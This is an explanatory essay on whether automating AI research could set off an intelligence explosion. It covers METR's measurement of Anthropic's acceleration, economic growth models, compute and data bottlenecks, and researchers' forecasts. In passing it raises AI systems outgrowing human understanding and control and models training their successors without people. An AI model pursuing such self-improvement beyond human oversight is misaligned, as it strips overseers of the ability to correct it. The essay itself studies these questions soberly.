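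Epoch AI finds that the index's top score has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than it did before. Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code when this speed-up began, so coding agents can't have caused it, and people who cite it as evidence of self-improvement have the order of events wrong.

Steady progress is also consistent with AI contributing to the research. If improvements get harder to find, a company needs ever more research to keep up the same pace, and agents may be supplying some of it. The index also has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether going from 160 to 170 takes as much work as going from 140 to 150.

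The people closest to the work disagree about the pace, sometimes within one company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that progress had become drastically faster and that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. That same month, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. The two statements are compatible if "drastically" means less than twofold, though the first suggests a larger speedup. The writer Ramez Naam asked in September where the intelligence explosion was, and pointed to flat results on OpenAI's real research tasks. OpenAI's November figures show success rates at least doubling, which weakens that part of his case but not his point that an explosion should be visible in the overall trend. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, concluded that AI had made AI researchers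 noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration.

Since then METR has published the most detailed study of the question. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training information, compute figures, unreleased models' results and staff interviews. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia* reports the main conclusion, that by October Anthropic was making about two years of progress per year, measured against its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a range from 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It concluded that faster growth in compute didn't explain the change, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use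 of AI in research and development.

If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Employees gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal polls on Slack in October, some said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Amdahl's law shows how both could be right. Suppose that 55 per cent of the time needed to improve a model is staff work that AI can speed up, and the rest goes on training runs, experiments and decisions that take as long as ever. Making the staff work 4 times faster makes the whole process

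1 / (0.45 + 0.55/4) ≈ 1.7

times faster. Making it 12 times faster brings the whole only to about 2. The 55 per cent is chosen to fit, so the sum doesn't confirm anyone's estimate, but it does show that a company full of people who feel several times faster need not be moving several times faster.

METR's result is the best evidence that the loop has begun to speed up progress at one company, but it has serious limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved in general. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than usual. *When AI Builds AI*, from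 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues more broadly that knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that they release it unevenly.

A near doubling at Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with a rise of 17 per cent on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, although the lower end of METR's range, 1.3, is fairly close. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its rivals, which the best score in the industry would not necessarily show if another company's model was ahead. Until somebody applies METR's method to a second company, a modest acceleration across the industry seems better supported than a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is not yet strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

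### Lambert's lossy loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models now improve their successors but expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that friction reduces the gains from each round of self-improvement, and that these losses grow as companies add agents and compute.

Much of the friction arises because improving one measure doesn't necessarily improve the model as a whole. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's prediction error, but people may not find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers make many changes work together without making the model worse in other ways. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He remembers the same hopes for AutoML, a set of methods for designing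 models automatically, which caused great excitement while he was a doctoral student but never changed his job.

Lambert says more agents don't solve this, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar things. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, agents that weren't given different starting hints converged on a few ideas. People are a limit too. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some can manage thirty or forty, but Lambert doubts that many could think up three or four hundred useful tasks a day. Managers also have to decide which projects get the most expensive compute, and he doesn't expect any company to give billions of dollars' worth of it to agents working from start to finish on their own.

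OpenAI's figures partly undercut the argument about numbers. By mid-October more than a tenth of its researchers were running at least 16 agents at once at their busiest, and agents increasingly start and direct other agents. A person doesn't have to divide a project into 300 tasks if a model can do it. Yet agents at Anthropic spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for people, which is the kind of loss Lambert means. Friction also seems to explain why output rose fourfold while the pace less than doubled.

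Anthropic's answer to him is that progress would speed up even if Claude never develops taste. If people spend nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude does everything else, each person can steer far more research than before. This holds as long as there are plenty of good directions. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so directions are not scarce at the moment. But people still have to choose among them, which takes longer when there are more ideas.

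### Clark's forecast

In his May 2026 newsletter, *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He gave 30 per cent for 2027. He expects a demonstration with a smaller, cheaper model within a year or two.

He argues that AI already does most of the engineering, and that engineering is most of the job. To support the first claim, he cites a long series of benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. To support the second, he says, as Anthropic does, that the field advances mostly through ordinary engineering and only rarely through new ideas. An uncreative AI could therefore advance the field, though more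 slowly than one with original ideas.

Clark and Lambert interpret results from PostTrainBench differently. In this test, an agent gets a small open model that has finished pretraining and has to improve its scores on various benchmarks. In April the best agents reached 25 to 28 per cent, while versions trained by the models' own makers reached 51 per cent. Clark finds it remarkable that agents already achieve about half the human result. Lambert expects rapid progress on the test but thinks that progress will mislead, because the last few points are much harder to gain than the rest and a specialised model may get worse at everything the benchmark leaves out. Scores near 51 per cent would support Clark only if the agents' models also did well on tests the agents had not been told about.

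Clark does not expect the loop to close sooner because, as of May, he could point to few examples of creativity in AI models. In one, a team tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems in mathematics and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. OpenAI has since announced that an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds, it would be a much stronger example. But Clark had warned that mathematics might be a special case, and a proof is easier to check than a new way of training a large model.

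His forecast is about autonomy, which would not necessarily speed up progress by itself. If no model can do what he forecasts by the end of 2028, he thinks the current approach to AI has some basic deficiency that people would have to find a way around.

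## When the loop would speed up and when it would fade

Even if an AI trained its successor with no human help, which Clark thinks may happen by the end of 2028, the next round of improvement could be slower than the last. Economists have a standard model for working out whether progress would speed up or slow down. They built it for ordinary industries, where research tends to get harder over time, and several groups have now applied it to AI.

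### The growth model

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that when *A* doubles, a company can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Let *L* stand for the amount of research labour. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, research adds to *A* at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for crowding. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress (2^0.6), because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

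growth rate = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

With *β* = 0.5 and a staff that never grows, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. Other industries have faced similar diminishing returns on research for decades. Cunningham and colleagues note that fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort just to keep growing steadily.

AI research differs because its product can do research. A better variety of wheat doesn't produce more plant breeders, but if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, and efficiency gains also make models cheaper to run, then doubling *A* lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. *L* then grows in step with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to

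*A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Progress speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. Economists usually express this as the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort, and ask whether it is above 1.

The table shows ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, with *β* = 0.5. The first doubling takes 4.5 months with AI or human researchers alike, which is the recent pace according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

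| Who does the research | *λ* | *r* | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human staff of fixed size | any | does not apply | 3% of the starting rate | 28 years |
| AI | 0.35 | 0.7 | 35% | 6.3 years |
| AI | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 3.8 years |
| AI | 0.6 | 1.2 | 200% | 2.8 years |

Papers define *r* differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for 1 + *λ* − *β*, the power of *A* in the equation once AI supplies the labour. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values differ. For example, *r* in the last row of the table is 1.2 here and 1.1 in Ord's notation.

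Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. They multiply the elasticities along a feedback loop to find its strength. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to the flow of new improvements. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.6. Existing efficiency also affects the flow directly, with an elasticity of 1 − *β*, or 0.5. The total is 1.1, which is above 1, so growth speeds up even while human labour and compute stay fixed. This self-sustaining acceleration lasts only until one of the elasticities falls.

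### What past progress suggests about *r*

Nobody has automated AI research, so estimates of *r* come from research done by people. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in research labour must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while the workforce doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5.

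Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions.

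Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if the estimates were right. Averaged over the three subfields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take five weeks.

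The 17-month figure depends on an unusually high *λ* of 1.40. This value means that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output, the opposite of crowding, whereas economists normally assume that *λ* is at most 1. If *λ* is 1 and the ratio *r* stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference *λ* − *β*. In the last row of the table, where *r* is 1.2, progress would be ten times as fast only after efficiency had improved ten-billion-fold, and it would probably hit some other limit long before that.

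The data have problems too. Ho and Whitfill count only people who have published papers in a field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrowed. Compute also grew fast in those years, and some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a great deal when training compute is large and much less when it is small. An estimate that credits such gains to researchers alone makes *r* too high for a future in which compute stops growing.

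Other errors make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates ignore progress in later stages of training and in scaffolds. They also treat a more capable model as a larger number of ordinary researchers, which understates the value of greater capability if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. I. J. Good's argument depended on that kind of gain, which these estimates leave out. Ord calls the process they describe a "labour explosion".

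### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to say how many researchers a better model is worth. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and ask how much more research a company gets done for each extra point. Their threshold comes from three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and compute that go into research. So each doubling of research effort has bought about one doubling of efficiency.
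2. Across models, doubling the training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on the index. Doubling the efficiency should do the same, because the company can get twice as much out of its compute.
3. For the loop to keep up its own pace, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again. That requires about 15 per cent a point, compounded continuously (ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15).

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

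By a rough calculation, the actual productivity gain so far is about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI had no effect on productivity at that time, and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain multiplies productivity by about 1.09 for each point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

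The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high, and it covers only people's own work, which is just part of research. METR's later study of Anthropic suggested that AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Over a similar rise in the index, that would be only 3 per cent a point. But these are averages, and the gain per point may have risen over time. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent (4^(1/8) ≈ 1.19), and the loop would already be above the threshold.

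The threshold could move too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that range from threefold to tenfold. If the true figure is ten and research inputs only triple, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. It rises if research inputs have been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. That is possible, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the nine economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A fair reading of these numbers is that the loop is below the threshold but getting closer, though the estimated distance is too rough to carry much weight.

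Calculations for one company can also miss part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows how companies can pass the threshold together when none passes it alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two rival companies leads to 0.7 of an improvement there in the next round and, through published papers and staff who change jobs, 0.4 of an improvement at the other. Either company's loop would fade on its own, but across the two companies each improvement leads to 1.1 improvements in the next round.

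### A large speed-up that fades

A lot could still happen if *r* is below 1, because automation itself may bring a large jump in labour. The formula describes only how progress changes after automation is complete.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. If the token count is off by a factor of ten, the figure could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

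If research labour grows a thousandfold, then under the values in the second row of the table (*λ* = 0.35, *r* = 0.7), progress becomes about 11 times as fast (1,000^0.35), even with this much crowding. The first doubling of efficiency takes 12 days instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 11 per cent longer than the one before, so the process fades from the start, but it still completes ten doublings in under seven months. Growth would slow to the rate before research labour grew only after efficiency had risen ten-million-fold, if it can rise that far.

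In reality the jump would happen over years, because companies are automating research bit by bit. Economists have tested these formulas only on growth rates of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether *λ* stays the same when labour grows a thousandfold. The calculation also leaves out the compute that experiments need. Still, progress could be dangerously fast without feeding on itself. Ord observes that a one-off tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

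### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) lists him among critics who think diminishing returns or more basic constraints would prevent AI from rapidly outgrowing human understanding and control.

The record of other industries supports his point about diminishing returns. But progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided research labour grows fast enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues estimate that even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether diminishing returns would make the loop fade therefore depends on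 *r*, and the available estimates fall on both sides of 1. His objection about constraints is harder to answer, because a shortage of something other than labour could stop the loop whatever the value of *r*.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million more AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Whether this limits progress depends on how well reasoning can replace training runs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, a company short of compute can largely make up for it with more labour, but if *σ* is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping.

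*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of the model, which make different assumptions about what a researcher needs.

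| What research requires | Estimated *σ* | When AI research could explode |
|---|---|---|
| A certain amount of compute | 2.58 | If *λ* is larger than *β* |
| A certain number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Only if ideas get easier to find |

A negative *σ* makes no sense in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two versions give different results because compute got cheaper each year, but the largest models grew so much that the cost of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. If the second version is right, an explosion is very unlikely, because it would require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans would already have been enough to start an explosion.

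The evidence is too limited to decide between them. It consists of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and lacks good figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

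In the middle case, where *σ* is exactly 1, labour has a fixed share in research, and the loop accelerates only if *r* times that share is above 1. An automatically generated summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a calculation in which compute's share is about two thirds. Labour's share would then be about a third, so *r* would have to be above about 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all well below that.

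The usual reply is that researchers don't need to test everything at full size. If an experiment a thousand times smaller gives a reliable answer, the same chips can run a thousand of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this makes research faster without changing whether it accelerates. For that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think this plausible and call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right. Much of a gain can disappear at larger scale: when Anthropic tried an agent's method on a production model, it gained only half a point, after a spectacular result on a small model.

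Software progress could still speed up under a strict compute limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post with nearly the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper, uses a common version of the formula in which *σ* is about 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent labour would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. With equal weight on compute and labour, the limit is 2^5, or 32. This would not be a runaway process, but 30 years of progress in one year would be hard to distinguish from a runaway process.

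### Data, and tasks that AI can't do

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have got around this by having models attempt problems, checking the results, and training the models on them. AI research should be one of the easier fields in which to produce such data, because an agent can change a training program and measure the effect. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, and in claims handling, a mistake may not show up until a roof leaks the following winter.

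Data may also explain more of past progress than the growth model allows. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress has been better data. Filtering pretraining text seems to be a one-time gain for a company, but building practice problems for later training could go on for much longer, and AI could take over more of it. OpenAI's agents still need help with most of this work, so the people who do it still limit the loop.

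Amdahl's law also applies to tasks that AI can't do. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast until AI takes over more of the tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that in their model such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Nobody has data on which research tasks will take longest to automate. The most likely candidate is judgement about which problems matter. In Field and colleagues' interviews with 25 AI researchers, 15 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. Two of them thought that AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

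### How short can one round get?

A company has to train, test and install a model before that model can help with the next one, a delay the growth equation leaves out by treating improvement as continuous. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each gain.

He uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so by this arithmetic the computers become infinitely fast within four years.

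If no round can take less than three months, because a factory has to make the chips, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, a steady 16-fold gain each year. Ord proves that with any fixed minimum on the generation time, growth can't become infinite by a particular date, no matter how much each round adds. If the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, growth does become infinite by a particular date, even if each round adds only the same small gain. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, do not shrink fast enough, because their total length has no limit.

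Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the result is useful because it shows what would end an acceleration. Large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model in much shorter rounds, as Cursor does every five hours, and more efficient methods can shorten training. But Ord expects the short loops to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else changes. The agents that rewrote their own scaffolds around a fixed model levelled off within a few hundred rounds, as he would predict.

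*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a limit on how fast the loop can grow. However much research a company does, the self-reinforcing part of its progress can multiply only once per development cycle. If each improvement leads to 1.5 more in the next cycle and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. A company can't raise that limit by hiring or copying more researchers, only by shortening the cycle or increasing the number of improvements each one leads to.

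Ord therefore thinks progress could plausibly start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens each round, settle at a fast but steady rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and then flatten as it approaches some ceiling. During the second phase, observers could not tell how long it would last. Capability that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after need not be heading for infinity, though many people would conclude that it was. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much more progress could speed up.

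### Faster AI research, unchanged claims office

So far only *A* has improved, and the insurer has no use for algorithmic efficiency in itself. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that ordinary work requires, and only the narrow ones appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. An AI company's loop could therefore keep accelerating without its model improving any faster at settling claims.

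This would happen if each gain in efficiency improved claims handling less than the last. Suppose efficiency doubles in six months and then again in three. If the first doubling cuts the claims agent's errors by 10 per cent and the second by 5 per cent, the insurer sees about the same monthly improvement in both periods, even though AI research has become twice as fast. The insurer's weak checker makes this quite likely. More efficient training helps a model learn from feedback, but disputed claims still take just as long to resolve. Similarly, Ord argues that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might do poorly at tasks where no program can rate the answer.

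Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it in software, games and mathematics. They say it could spread if a system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores discovered how to learn from very few examples and update its weights while in use. AI research would then have produced continual learning, the ability Patel says is missing, and the claims office would get it all at once.

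### Revenue from ordinary work

Ordinary work can also feed the loop, because customers pay for it. A better model earns the AI company more money, which it spends on compute and data to produce a still better model. Davidson and colleagues combine this economic loop with the technological one and find that growth becomes explosive when the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

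So no single loop has to pass the threshold of 1 by itself. At 9 per cent a point, the research loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe has a strength of about 0.6, and the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody has measured whether they do, since this requires knowing how much extra revenue a more capable model brings in and how much extra capability that revenue buys. Replacing ten claims adjusters contributes directly to self-improvement only through this revenue.

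There are reasons to expect this route to be slower. The company can install a better algorithm at once, but data centres and chip factories take years to build, and opponents can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests. Businesses have also been slow to gain much from AI. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. AI companies' revenue has nevertheless roughly tripled each year, and investors supply most of what these companies spend. For now, the loop therefore depends on the earnings investors expect from AI as well as its current earnings. This lets the loop grow faster than the claims office's fees alone could fund, but it could break if investors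 lost confidence.

The six-year figure deserves caution for the reason Ord gives. The model has stopped describing anything real by the date its curve becomes infinite, and we can infer little from that date about how far growth gets before then.

### What researchers expect

The most prominent assessment is by Chan and colleagues, from September 2026. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, and conclude that there is a coherent path to one that fits the evidence. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They say productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold, but newer systems are probably getting close.

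The researchers acknowledge that the evidence on each obstacle is thin, but none of the doubts above overturns the conclusion that an explosion is possible. The claim that the threshold is near is weaker, because it rests on a calibration by Cunningham and colleagues that they regard as a first draft. The literature is also small and interconnected. Whitfill is an author of both estimates of *r* and *σ* and of the 15 per cent threshold, and Tom Davidson worked on both the simulation and the assessment that cites it. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

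Forecasters have been more doubtful. In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of past predictions) how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers in August and September of the same year. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the interviews contained doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, and compute came up as a limit in 11 of them and data in five.

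Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding agents to automated research, while academics more often expected that getting there would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be wrong. Academics replied that companies have investors to impress, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being taken for a crackpot. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, so the split doesn't show that working there teaches them something the academics don't know.

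The interview sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but most didn't take part, and they chose many of them because they had written about self-improvement or knew someone who had. The interviews also predate nearly all the company measurements from 2026, which might have changed minds on either side.
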